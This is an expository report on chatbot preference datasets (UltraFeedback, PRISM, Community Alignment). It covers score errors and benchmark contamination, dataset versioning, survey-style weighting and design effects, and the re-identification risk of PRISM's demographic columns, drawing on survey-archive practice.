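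People further down the chain often learn of such problems by chance. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a post on a model's discussion page, the user YodelJudo asks whether the model has inherited the overlap from H4's pairs and whether a version trained on clean data will follow. People can even lose track of whether the raters were human. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a model on Argilla's cleaned pairs and describe the pairs as "human-labeled" in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*.

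### Four scores, one verdict

Even with correct scores, binarization discards information. A response can be very helpful but slightly untruthful, and the pair records only whether it won or lost. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, examines which kind of quality UltraFeedback's pairs reflect. The study scored both responses in 500 random pairs with other reward models and counted how often the "chosen" one scored higher.

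| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's verdict |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety score only | 45.2% |

The first two results fit those of Djuhera and colleagues, who found that a different reward model agreed with 70–80% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and three similar datasets. The workshop study interprets the third result as a sign that the verdicts encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality.

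The numbers support a weaker claim. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so 45.2% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The pairs were a random sample, and most requests in a general dataset raise no safety question. For those requests, a safety score may reflect something incidental, such as response length. A clearer test would use only requests where the helpful response and the safe one differ. The second and third scorers are also parts of the same model.

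Binarization also cannot have discarded a judgement about safety, because safety was not one of the four aspects GPT-4 rated. Cui and colleagues write that they did not deliberately include safety-oriented conversations either. Their choice of aspects settled how much safety would count before anyone made pairs.

For the aspects that GPT-4 did score, the loss is easier to show. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) calculated how a model's parameters would have to change to improve on each aspect. The four sets of changes were only moderately similar, with an average similarity of 0.51, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Kim and Lee assigned each pair to the aspect on which the two responses differed most, trained a separate add-on to the model for each aspect, and merged the four. The merged model had a higher average across five benchmarks than models trained in the usual way, although one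 of the five was TruthfulQA. Kim and Lee could train by aspect only because their copy of the data still had the aspect scores. They also discarded pairs in which the "chosen" response did not score higher on any aspect and trimmed the rest to balance the four aspects, reducing 36,000 pairs to 22,000.

### How a survey numbers its corrections

Survey archives expect to find errors after release. The European Social Survey, which has run every two years since 2002, publishes each round in numbered editions, and the 2018 round has reached edition 3.2. Early editions contain the countries whose data were ready, and later ones add countries and correct mistakes, with notes on what changed.

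Every row of the file also repeats the edition number and the date of production in separate columns. If a researcher merges the survey with other data, those columns go into the new file unless the researcher deletes them. Someone who receives the merged file years later can look up the edition and check the notes for known errors. H4's pairs had no such column, and adding one would have taken almost no work.

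A citation needs the same precision. For years the European Social Survey used a single DOI for all editions of a round, so a citation without the edition number was ambiguous. Its newer DOIs identify the edition. The UK Data Service assigns a new DOI when a correction could alter results, and records smaller corrections, such as fixing a spelling mistake in a label, in a change log. Under that rule, OpenBMB's correction would have needed a new DOI. Earlier editions stay in the archive, so others can repeat an analysis on the same data, including its errors.

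Users of the European Social Survey have to register before they download data, so the survey can contact them. Registration does not reach people who got the file from a colleague or a merged dataset. It would have missed most users of UltraFeedback, because they were using copies. They would have depended on the maker of their copy to pass on news of the error, and the maker would have needed to know which version of the original the copy came from. The joint file of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey lists the versions of its source data.

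### What Git records and what it leaves out

Hugging Face stores datasets and models in Git, a system that keeps every saved version of a set of files. Each version, called a commit, has a unique identifier, and anyone can fetch an old one. This makes earlier versions easier to get than at many archives, where a user may have to ask staff for them.

A commit shows that something changed, but often not why or whom it affects. When Argilla added its account of the scoring error to the Notus page, Git recorded each new line, but the commit message is "Update README.md", which would also fit a typo fix. For large data files, the website does not show changes line by line, so readers can see that a file is different but not which scores changed.

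Git also does not connect a copy to its source. The Notus page has a machine-readable field for the model's training dataset, but it lists only the dataset's name, not the commit. Software that loads a dataset by name normally fetches the latest version, so two teams that both cite "H4's pairs" may have trained on different data. Citing the commit as well would show which version each team used.

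Hugging Face lets the owner of a dataset create a DOI for it, but does not require one. A DOI also helps only if the record behind it is right. The catalogue of TIB, a German national library, has had a DOI for *Ultrafeedback* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) since December 2024. The record credits people who wrote a paper that used the data. It does not list Cui and colleagues, who made UltraFeedback, as authors, and it doesn't give a version. If a researcher cited that DOI, readers would have a permanent link but could not use it to find out whether the researcher had used the faulty scores.

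### A version record for a derived dataset

The table below shows what a record for H4's pairs could have looked like if the team had rebuilt them after OpenBMB's correction. The version numbers are invented. The source line matters most because a program could use the exact commit recorded there to check whether the source had changed since and alert the maker of the copy. People who train models on the pairs would have to copy the version number into their own documentation for the warning to reach the next user.

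| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, replaces 1.0 |
| Source | OpenBMB's UltraFeedback, with the identifier of the commit from 29 December 2023 |
| Rater | GPT-4, with the exact version and the prompt |
| How the pairs were made | "Chosen" has the highest **overall** score. "Rejected" is one of the other three at random |
| Correction to scores | Some responses in 1.0 had a 10 where GPT-4's critique was very negative. A list gives every pair that changed |
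| Correction to prompts | TruthfulQA questions removed |
| Who is affected | Anyone who trained on 1.0, including the makers of Zephyr. TruthfulQA results for those models are not valid |
| Earlier version | 1.0 stays available under its own DOI, for replication only |

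## PRISM and Community Alignment: whom the raters represent and how to weight them

UltraFeedback's scores came from a model, so they don't represent any population. PRISM and Community Alignment contain people's own opinions, and both teams set out to recruit many kinds of people. PRISM, from a group led by researchers in Oxford, has 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Community Alignment, from Meta, has 3,603 raters in five countries. Both teams recorded who gave each judgement, so an analyst can check whether the raters resemble the people a chatbot serves and correct the results if they don't.

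### How the two teams found their raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes a study in two stages. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they think AI should behave. They then talked with chatbots on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. The team gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, so the ratings reflect participants' own opinions rather than a shared rubric.

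All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. For the UK and the US, the team bought Prolific's "representative sample", which roughly matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it opened 31 smaller studies, nearly all limited to one country each, and spread the places across world regions. The team could recruit only people on Prolific who were fluent in English, and all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Of PRISM's participants born in the Middle East, 94% come from Israel. Nearly half of all participants live in the UK or the US. The figure of 75 countries is correct, but it is little evidence that PRISM captures opinion in any of them.

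Community Alignment was motivated by a different concern, that chatbots' responses are too alike for people to express different preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired raters through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At each turn of a conversation, the rater picked the best of four responses. The dataset has 233,319 of these comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same prompt, whereas in PRISM everyone wrote their own prompts.

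Zhang and colleagues also selected subsets of raters, 2,215 people in all, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. They explain in a footnote that they avoid calling these subsets "representative" because a properly representative sample would match the population on more than these three characteristics. They are less careful in the abstract, where they describe the whole dataset as the "most representative" of its kind.

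For a separate survey in the same paper, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries and matched them to the population on education and region as well. These 15,000 people judged responses to a fixed set of 60 prompts. They supplied none of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, so a citation of Community Alignment should give the number of raters as 3,603.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | YouGov survey |
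|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, of whom 1,396 had conversations | 3,603 | 15,000 |
| Where they live | 38 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | The same five |
| Recruited through | Prolific | A data-labelling platform | YouGov |
| Matched on | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US only | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the balanced subsets only | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US |
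| People in the matched part | 473 | 2,215 | 15,000 |
| Typical number of judgements per person | 19 | 67 | 20 |

### What a survey weight is

A survey weight is a number that sets how much each respondent counts towards estimates for a population. Survey teams usually calculate it in steps.

The first step corrects for unequal chances of selection. Suppose interviewers choose addresses at random and then question one adult at each. The only adult at a chosen address is certain to be questioned, while each adult in a two-adult household has an even chance. The respondent from the two-adult household therefore gets double the weight, to make up for the adult who wasn't questioned. In general, the selection weight is 1 divided by the person's probability of selection. Nobody can calculate it for PRISM or Community Alignment, because people chose to sign up and no one knows how likely any given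 person was to do so.

The second step compares the sample with known population figures, usually from a census. In post-stratification, the team divides people into cells, such as women aged 25 to 34 from one ethnic group. Each person's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The method fails when a cell is empty, because there is no one to weight. Kirk and colleagues, for example, had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 in their sample.

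Raking avoids most empty cells by using only the totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on gender, then does the same for age, which makes the gender match slightly less accurate, and repeats both steps until both traits match. The table shows an invented sample of 100 people with too many men and too many young people, drawn from a population split evenly on both traits.

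| | People in the sample | After matching gender | After matching age | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Older men | 20 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| Younger women | 20 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Older women | 20 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

A younger man in this sample gets a weight of about 0.73 (29.3 divided by 40) and an older woman about 1.46. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, teach a third method, which estimates each subgroup's opinion with a statistical model and combines the estimates in proportion to the subgroups' shares of the population. The method can estimate the opinion of a subgroup with no one in the sample by using data from similar subgroups.

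An archive that distributes weights also has to explain them. The European Social Survey's data include a selection weight, a second weight that also corrects for age, gender, education and region, and a third that accounts for each country's population. The documentation explains what went into each and when to use it. The third matters when researchers pool countries. India would contribute about two-thirds of the average if Community Alignment's five countries were weighted by adult population, but only a fifth if they were weighted equally. Either choice may be reasonable, but in an unweighted average, each country's influence depends on how many comparisons the platform happened to deliver.

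Weighting corrects a sample only for the traits used to compute the weights. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that online workers tend to be younger, better educated and poorer than other people, and to spend more time at home and alone. Neither PRISM's matching nor Community Alignment's covers education, income or time at home. The same course includes a 2016 test in which Pew Research Center compared online surveys with 20 known facts about Americans. The best opt-in sample was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Pew's own panel, recruited by random selection, was off by 7.8, so random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

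### Weighting people or leaving them out

In a sample of 250 people, a group that makes up 40% of the population might account for only 50 people, or 20%. If 70% of this group and 40% of everyone else prefer response A to response B, then 52% of the population prefers A, but only 46% of the sample does. The sample gives the wrong winner, and so would a sample of 25,000 with the same imbalance.

To correct this with weights, each of the 50 people counts as 40/20 = 2 and each of the other 200 counts as 60/80 = 0.75. The weighted share is then 52%. The price is some precision, because the estimate now leans heavily on 50 people. Survey researchers express this as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give an estimate of the same precision. A common approximation is

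$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(50 \times 2 + 200 \times 0.75)^2}{50 \times 2^2 + 200 \times 0.75^2} = \frac{62{,}500}{312.5} = 200$$

The other way to correct the imbalance is to discard people until the shares are right. The 50 people have to make up 40% of those who remain, so only 75 of the other 200 can be kept, and the sample shrinks to 125. Its margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for the weighted sample.

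Kirk and colleagues first excluded participants who had not completed an equal number of each kind of conversation, who had withheld their age, gender or ethnicity, or who were non-binary, a category missing from the census figures. They then tried to sample 300 of the remaining participants in each country, matching the census share of every combination of age, gender and ethnicity. When a combination had too few people, they included everyone in it.

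| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 341 | 386 |
| Eligible for the balanced sample | 283 | 297 |
| In the balanced sample | 243 | 230 |

The final step removed 14% of the eligible people in the UK and 23% in the US. These losses are far smaller than the half lost in the example, partly because the team accepted an imperfect match. Some groups' shares still differ from the census by as much as seven percentage points. The UK sample has too few people over 65, and the US sample has too many white people. Some targets could not have been met exactly anyway because they were not whole numbers. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24, for example, was 0.83 people.

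Raking would have kept everyone in both samples (283 and 297 people) and matched the target totals for age, gender and ethnicity, but it would have given large weights to a few people from underrepresented groups. Kirk and colleagues recognise that a smaller sample is also less representative on traits that weren't matched, such as income. This favours weighting when it keeps more of the sample.

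Their solution has one advantage, which is that it is hard to misuse. They published the whole dataset with a column that marks who belongs to each balanced sample. In effect, the column is a weight of 1 or 0, and any spreadsheet can filter on it. Proper weights are harder to use, and many users get them wrong even when the documentation is good. West, Sakshaug and Aurelien (2016), in *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses of Survey Data?*, reviewed 145 publications based on a long-running set of US surveys of scientists and engineers. They found that errors in handling the surveys' design were common, and showed on the same data that such errors can seriously distort results. Machine learning researchers, few of whom have any training in surveys, would probably do no better. PRISM could also have included a proper weight for more careful users. Anyone can still calculate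 one, because the age, gender and ethnicity columns are public.

### PRISM's codebooks and the slips in its paper

PRISM has four codebooks, one each for the survey, the conversations, the individual rated responses and the metadata. They resemble the General Social Survey's codebooks much more closely than anything Anthropic published with the Helpful and Harmless dataset does. A typical entry has the wording of the question, the number of missing values, a count of each answer, and a label showing whether participants reported the information or the researchers derived it afterwards.

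The notes cover details that could mislead people who did not collect the data. According to one note, the column on how often participants use chatbots has 247 empty cells because those participants had not reported using one and so were never shown the question. Another covers the sliders, which run from 0 to 100 in the survey but from 1 to 100 in the conversations because two different programs recorded them. Without that note, an analyst comparing the columns might mistake a 0 for an error.

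The paper is less reliable than its codebooks. Its appendix on census balancing states that the team had 386 people in the UK sample and 341 in the US sample, but the recruitment table has these figures the other way round. A third table, on where participants live, lists 386 people in the US and 340 in the UK, so the appendix is almost certainly wrong. A reader who relied on it would conclude that the UK sample lost more of its people before balancing began (27%, against 13% in the US), when the US sample actually lost more (23%, against 17% in the UK).

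The second slip concerns another subset, in which everyone has equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation. The text gives its size as 6,669 conversations, but the codebook gives 6,696. The codebook also counts 1,315 conversations outside the subset, which brings its total to the correct 8,011, so the text evidently has two digits swapped.

Neither slip affects the data, and a difference of 27 conversations will not change anyone's results. Both are easy to resolve because the documentation repeats the same facts in several places and includes full counts. At ICPSR, a second curator checks a colleague's work and would have a good chance of catching both slips before release. But archives miss errors too, as when the European Values Study published one question's answers under another question's name for two countries.

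### What 65 judgements from one person are worth

Weights correct for who is in the data but not for how often each person appears. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per rater, and comparisons from the same rater are not independent. Someone who likes long answers will tend to pick the longer response each time, so after the first few choices, the rest add little information about how common that taste is.

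Survey researchers meet the same problem when they interview several people in one village, and they measure it with the design effect. This is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. If ρ is 0, a rater's judgements are no more alike than those of different raters, and if ρ is 1, one judgement determines all the rater's others. The effective sample size is the total number of judgements divided by the design effect.

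For illustration, suppose ρ is 0.05, meaning that choices by the same rater are only slightly correlated. With 65 comparisons per rater, the design effect is about 4.2, so Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons contain about as much information as 56,000 independent ones. The table applies the same ρ to the other datasets, using Zhang and colleagues' count of 115 raters for the Helpful and Harmless data.

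| | Comparisons | Raters | Average per rater | Design effect if ρ = 0.05 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 75 | 2,300 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,396 | 19 | 1.9 | 14,000 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 4.2 | 56,000 |

PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, but it may contain several times as much information about what people in general prefer. The difference in information is probably even larger, because the formula assumes that all raters contributed equally, while roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's early data.

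The result depends heavily on ρ. For Community Alignment, a ρ of 0.01 would leave the equivalent of about 142,000 comparisons, and a ρ of 0.2 only about 17,000. No single value is correct, since ρ will be high for a matter of taste such as length and low for a question with an obvious answer. If an analyst also weights the raters, the two reductions roughly multiply. Weights that shrink the effective sample by a fifth, as in the example of 250 people, would reduce 56,000 to about 45,000.

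All this concerns estimates for a population, such as the share of people who prefer a cautious answer. Someone who wants a chatbot to adapt to each user needs many judgements from the same person, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues collected so many. Neither design is better for every purpose, and a dataset's total number of comparisons doesn't show which one it used.

These calculations require records that show which judgements came from the same rater. PRISM and Community Alignment identify each rater by a code, so an analyst can estimate ρ and widen the margins of error to match, as Kirk and colleagues did when they studied which people raise which topics. The codes also let an analyst test a reward model on people whose choices were not in its training data. If some of a rater's choices are in the training data and the rest are in the test, the model can score well by learning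 that person's habits. The released Helpful and Harmless records have no codes, so users have to treat all 169,000 comparisons as independent. If ρ were 0.05, the resulting margins of error would be more than eight times too narrow. However, rater codes also make people easier to identify, because they link everything a person wrote.

### PAIR: weighting by copying labels

Training software often can't apply weights. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) avoids this problem by copying records. Eckman (2025), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a talk with the same title as the 2026 course, lists three steps: collect the raters' characteristics, calculate weights, and duplicate labels from groups that have too few.

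The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation. They started with 3,000 tweets, each of which 15 people had labelled as offensive or not, and invented two types of rater, A and B, each making up half of the population. They then built several versions of the training data.

| Version | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Too few B | 6 | 3 |
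| Too many A | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus 3 copies |

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that an unbalanced group of raters left the models' accuracy largely unchanged but harmed their calibration. A well-calibrated model would give a score of 0.3 to tweets that 30% of the population find offensive. Duplicating the labels from underrepresented raters corrected the calibration.

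This pattern makes sense because if the share of raters who call a tweet offensive falls from 80% to 70%, the majority verdict stays the same, and a test that checks only the verdict misses the change. The result matters more for a reward model than for a simple filter, because the gap between two scores affects how strongly reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's behavior.

However, the copies add no information. Each type B label has a weight of 2 in the adjusted version, so the twelve labels have an effective sample size of (6 + 6)² / (6 + 12) = 8, which is less than the original nine. The copies need a marker, because a user who receives the adjusted file without an explanation may mistake it for twelve independent opinions. The simulation also made the method's task easier, because the researchers knew exactly which two types of rater existed and how common each was. With real people,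 the trait that shapes their judgements may not have been recorded.

### When to weight a reward model's training data

Population weights make sense only for labels that record raters' opinions, not for labels that apply a company's rubric. Eckman and colleagues add that expertise matters more than representativeness for specialised tasks. Even for opinion labels, the developer first has to specify which population the weights should represent, because a chatbot's users differ from the general public.

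Once the developer has chosen a population, weighting is simple. In ordinary training, every comparison has the same influence on the reward model. With weights, the model instead minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log P(\text{choice}_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made, and *w* is the rater's weight. In the example of 250 people, the unweighted data would teach the model to score response B 0.16 higher than A, because 46% of people in the sample chose A. The weighted data would teach it to score A 0.08 higher. A chatbot trained on these scores would move in opposite directions in the two cases. But a sample of 250 cannot reliably distinguish either share from 50%, and a developer would need many such comparisons before trusting the reversal.

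Weighting changes the result only if the people missing from the sample have different preferences from those who took part, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, the order depended on who was rating. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. But chance may explain much of this, because only 60 participants were born in Asia, and the team found that the order of the top ten models varies considerably even between samples of 100 people. In the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues measured whether people prefer responses with traditional or secular values, and with an emphasis on security or self-expression. For everyday requests, average preferences were similar across the five countries, but people within each country differed widely. Weighting the countries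 differently would hardly have changed the overall averages, though it might for other kinds of request.

Weighting participants in PRISM also changes the weight of each topic, because older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones did. A developer who doubles the weight of older people therefore gives conversations about travel more influence on the reward model, even if older and younger people judge travel advice the same way. Community Alignment's shared prompts avoid this problem because a developer can weight the raters of a given prompt without changing the mix of prompts. Large weights can also amplify one person's quirks. If a rater with a weight of 10 supplied 65 comparisons, that person's quirks count as much as those of ten ordinary raters.

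Weighting also cannot recover preferences that none of the responses offered to raters expressed. A questionnaire that leaves out an answer has the same problem, however well its makers choose the respondents. Zhang and colleagues had models answer everyday requests and checked how often a set of four responses included at least one with traditional values. The average was 15% when the models generated each response independently and 60% when they were asked for four responses that "represent diverse values". The researchers then had GPT-4o play a rater who always favours a particular set of values, and trained models on its choices. The models hardly changed when the choices were among PRISM's responses, but with the more varied responses they beat their original versions on those values about 70% to 90% of the time. Community Alignment generates three of the four responses at the start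 of each conversation by asking for diverse values.

Even an average weighted to match the population perfectly may be the wrong target, because it can serve a minority badly. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting groups of PRISM participants choose one model for everybody. In the US, no model was the favourite of more than 45% of the people who saw it alongside three others. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose models that pleased the whole population slightly more, but non-white Americans were worse off. A developer who cares about how minorities fare has to look at each group separately, which may mean recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would call for.

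The case for weights is strongest in testing. A developer can train on all the comparisons, including the extra ones from small groups, and then use weights to estimate how many people in a named population prefer the finished chatbot. If the weights are poor, the developer can correct them and recalculate the estimate in minutes, whereas correcting weights in the training data means training the model again.

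## PRISM's demographic columns: protecting raters' identities

The PRISM alignment project set out to broaden the small group of people whose preferences shape chatbots used by hundreds of millions. To show whose preferences the data contain, the team published each participant's ratings alongside their age band, country, religion and many other details. These demographic columns can also single a participant out. The risk is greatest for the people the team worked hardest to find, because few other participants share their country or religion.

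### What the public file contains about each participant

PRISM's survey codebook lists these personal fields, which anyone can download. Each field's number of values includes "prefer not to say" if someone chose it.

| Field | Values in the public file |
|---|---|
| Age | 7, in bands from 18–24 to 65+ |
| Gender | 4 |
| Education | 9 |
| Employment, marital status | 8 and 5 |
| English proficiency | 5 |
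| Ethnicity | 264 entries in participants' own words, and grouped versions with 9 and 7 values |
| Religion | 137 entries in participants' own words, and grouped versions with 12 and 6 values |
| Country of birth | 75 |
| Country of residence | 38 |
| Recruitment study | 33 locations |
| Time of finishing the survey | 1,492, exact to the second |

The survey asked for an age band, so the team never held birth dates that could leak. But in other fields, some categories contain only one or two participants. Twenty-three countries of birth have one participant each, and so do four countries of residence. The two smallest recruitment studies have one and two participants. Kirk and colleagues also published how many Prolific workers met their criteria in each country, and the figures for those two studies are 11 and 6. They write that some countries had too few active workers to balance by gender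 without compromising privacy. Yet the public file gives each participant's country and, unless they declined to answer, their gender.

The 264 entries for ethnicity represent fewer than 264 ethnic groups, since people word the same answer differently. But entries run to 99 characters for ethnicity and 112 for religion, which is long enough for a sentence. The team also sorted the entries into broader groups, which makes analysis easier but doesn't protect raters, because the original words were published alongside the groups.

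The finishing time is a less obvious risk. It has 1,492 distinct values for 1,500 people, so anyone who knows when a participant finished, perhaps from a message the participant sent afterwards, could probably identify that person's record.

To protect participants' identities, the PRISM team replaced Prolific's worker IDs with its own codes. It also scanned all 106,554 pieces of text with software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. The software flagged 1,111 pieces, 167 of them written by participants. The researchers read those 167 and found no personal information. The terms of use forbid any attempt to identify participants. Participants can ask the team to delete their entries, and it promises to act within 30 days of confirming who they are.

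None of these measures changes the demographic columns. The scan covers only text, and even there it can miss details that identify people. The ban is hard to enforce because the team does not know who has downloaded the file, and deleting data does not remove it from copies already downloaded. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their precautions, "the risk for deanonymisation remains".

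### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

A quasi-identifier is a field, such as age, country or occupation, that does not name a person but can identify one when combined with other fields. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and postal code. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%. Even at the lower figure, most Americans could be identified from three facts that many of their acquaintances know.

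PRISM has no birth dates or postal codes, but it has many other demographic columns. Six age bands, three genders, eight levels of education, seven kinds of employment, four marital statuses and 37 countries of residence make 149,184 possible combinations, or about 100 for every participant. Participants cluster in the common combinations, but many probably have one that no other participant shares.

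The usual measure of this risk is k-anonymity. For each row *i*, count the rows that have the same values on all the quasi-identifiers, including the row itself, and call the result $f_i$. The file's k is the smallest of these counts:

$$k = \min_i f_i$$

If k is 5, everyone in the file looks the same as at least four others. If k is 1, at least one person is unique.

A rater who is unique in the sample may not be unique in the population. Suppose *F* people in the population share a combination of traits, but only one of them is in the sample. Someone looking for a particular one of these people, without knowing who took part, has a 1 in *F* chance that the matching row belongs to that person. PRISM's recruitment figures show how much *F* can vary. In the UK, 33,678 Prolific workers met the study's criteria. If they were spread evenly over six age bands and two genders, each combination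 would have about 2,800 people. Another country had only 11 eligible workers, so a combination of age band and gender could easily match just one of them.

This protection disappears if the searcher knows that the person took part, because being unique in the sample is then enough to identify them. Participants may well tell a colleague or a partner about a study in which they argued with chatbots about abortion or religion.

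### Ten invented participants

The table below shows ten invented people who rated a cautious chatbot answer from 1 to 100. The three columns on the right show what an archive might release in place of the original age, country and work status.

| Row | Age | Country | Work | Rating | Age released | Place released | Work released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Peru | Student | 40 | 20–29 | South America | Student |
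| 2 | 27 | Bolivia | Student | 60 | 20–29 | South America | Student |
| 3 | 31 | Peru | Employed | 50 | 30–39 | South America | Employed |
| 4 | 38 | Bolivia | Employed | 80 | 30–39 | South America | Employed |
| 5 | 71 | Peru | Retired | 90 | 70+ | South America | Retired |
| 6 | 84 | Peru | Retired | 60 | 70+ | South America | Retired |
| 7 | 33 | Thailand | Employed | 30 | 30–39 | Southeast Asia | Employed |
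| 8 | 35 | Laos | Employed | 70 | 30–39 | Southeast Asia | Employed |
| 9 | 39 | Thailand | Employed | 40 | 30–39 | Southeast Asia | *masked* |
| 10 | 38 | Thailand | Retired | 20 | 30–39 | Southeast Asia | *masked* |

At first every row is unique. Recoding replaces exact values with broader ones, here regions and ten-year age bands. It leaves three people unique: the two oldest and the retired person in row 10. Top-coding puts everyone above a limit into one group. With a top group of 70 and over, rows 5 and 6 become identical.

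Row 10 still matches no other row, so the archive uses suppression, which means blanking a value. Blanking the work status in row 10 alone would not be enough, because rows 7 to 9 would still have "employed", and anyone looking for a retired person would know that the blank was theirs. The archive therefore has to blank the work status in a second row. It picks row 9, and k rises to 2.

| Step | People still unique | What an analyst can no longer see |
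|---|---|---|
| Recoding | 3 | Thailand's average rating is 30 and Laos's is 70. The region's is 40 |
| Top-coding | 1 | The 71-year-old gave 90 and the 84-year-old 60. The group's average is 75 |
| Suppression | 0 | The average among retired people is 57. Without row 10 it appears to be 75 |

Suppression does the most damage here because it removes the raters with the most unusual demographics. In a dataset meant to capture minority views, those raters would often have unusual opinions too.

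A k of 2 is also low, and archives commonly want at least 3 or 5. K-anonymity doesn't hide what the people in a group have in common. Someone who knows that the retiree from Thailand took part can narrow the search to rows 9 and 10. The ratings of the cautious answer in those rows are 40 and 20, so the searcher learns that the retiree disliked it without knowing which row is theirs.

A masked value needs its own code, or analysts will mistake it for a refusal. Brandeis University's *Data Extract Codebook*, written for merging many surveys into one file, has separate codes for masked data, refusals and questions that a survey did not ask. Masking and recoding also make the data harder to weight. An archive can calculate the weights from the full file and publish them without that file, but it then has to check that an unusual weight does not reveal the group it applies to.

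Survey organisations accept such losses even in rich countries with large populations. Pew Research Center (2025) never publishes raw profile answers such as year of birth from its American Trends Panel, whose members answer its surveys repeatedly. It also coarsens some of the demographic variables it releases.

PRISM could have protected raters better by deleting the finer demographic columns. This would have taken a few minutes, because the team had already recoded them into broader categories. The smallest group in the 12-value version of religion has three people, compared with 30 in the six-value version. For ethnicity, the figures are eight and 39. The team would still have had to decide what to do about researchers who need the finer columns.

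### Graded access and the Five Safes

An archive can also leave the data intact and restrict who may use them. Many do so with the Five Safes, a framework that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s to let researchers work with confidential records.

| Safe | Question | A strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A panel approves each project |
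| People | Can these users be trusted with it? | Researchers take a course and sign an agreement |
| Settings | Can the data leak from where they work? | They work on the archive's own servers and cannot download anything |
| Data | How easily could the file identify someone? | Staff remove names and reduce detail |
| Outputs | Could the published results identify someone? | Staff check every table before it leaves |

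The five work together, so the data can keep more detail when the people, setting and outputs are tightly controlled. When anyone can download a file for any purpose, all the protection has to come from the data itself. PRISM was released this way but kept much of the detail.

The UK Data Service and ICPSR both sort files into levels, though their middle levels differ.

| Level | UK Data Service | ICPSR |
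|---|---|---|
| Open | "Open" files, without registration | Public-use files, some of them for member institutions only |
| Registered | "Safeguarded" files, for users who register and accept a licence. Some also need the depositor's permission | Restricted files that researchers download under a signed agreement with rules for storing them |
| Secure environment | "Controlled" files, which trained researchers analyse in the service's SecureLab | A virtual enclave on ICPSR's servers, and a locked room in Michigan for the most sensitive files |

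One study can have files at several levels of access, as the European Values Study does with its main file and its separate file of sensitive variables.

### How PRISM's columns could be split

The split below leaves aside the conversations and participants' descriptions of themselves, which need a review of their own.

| Level | Columns |
|---|---|
| Open | Ratings, three age bands (18–34, 35–54, 55+), nine regions of birth, week of finishing, and published totals for the other traits |
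| Registered | Six age bands, gender, education, employment, marital status, the broadest groups for ethnicity and religion, date of finishing, the markers for the balanced samples, and country of residence if it has at least 50 participants |
| Secure environment | Every country of birth and residence, ethnicity and religion in participants' own words, recruitment study, and exact time of finishing |

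Nine regions and three age bands make 27 combinations, averaging about 56 people each. In the smallest regions, which have 50 people each, the average is about 17. The team would still have to count the people in each combination before release. PRISM's existing region column would need one change, because one of its regions has a single participant.

Leaving gender out of the open file is a loss, because it is one of the first things analysts compare. But PRISM has 21 non-binary participants, and including gender would make many of them identifiable as the only non-binary participant in their region and age group. Masking their answers would fail for the same reason as in row 10 of the example. Registered users would see the full column.

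The threshold of 50 would still preserve country of residence for most participants. Nine countries reach it, and 81% of participants live in one of them. The next largest has 18. Removing exact times would also lose little useful information. Attacks on PRISM's interface interrupted some participants on 28 November and 1 December 2023, and an analyst may want to exclude those sessions, but would need only the date to do so.

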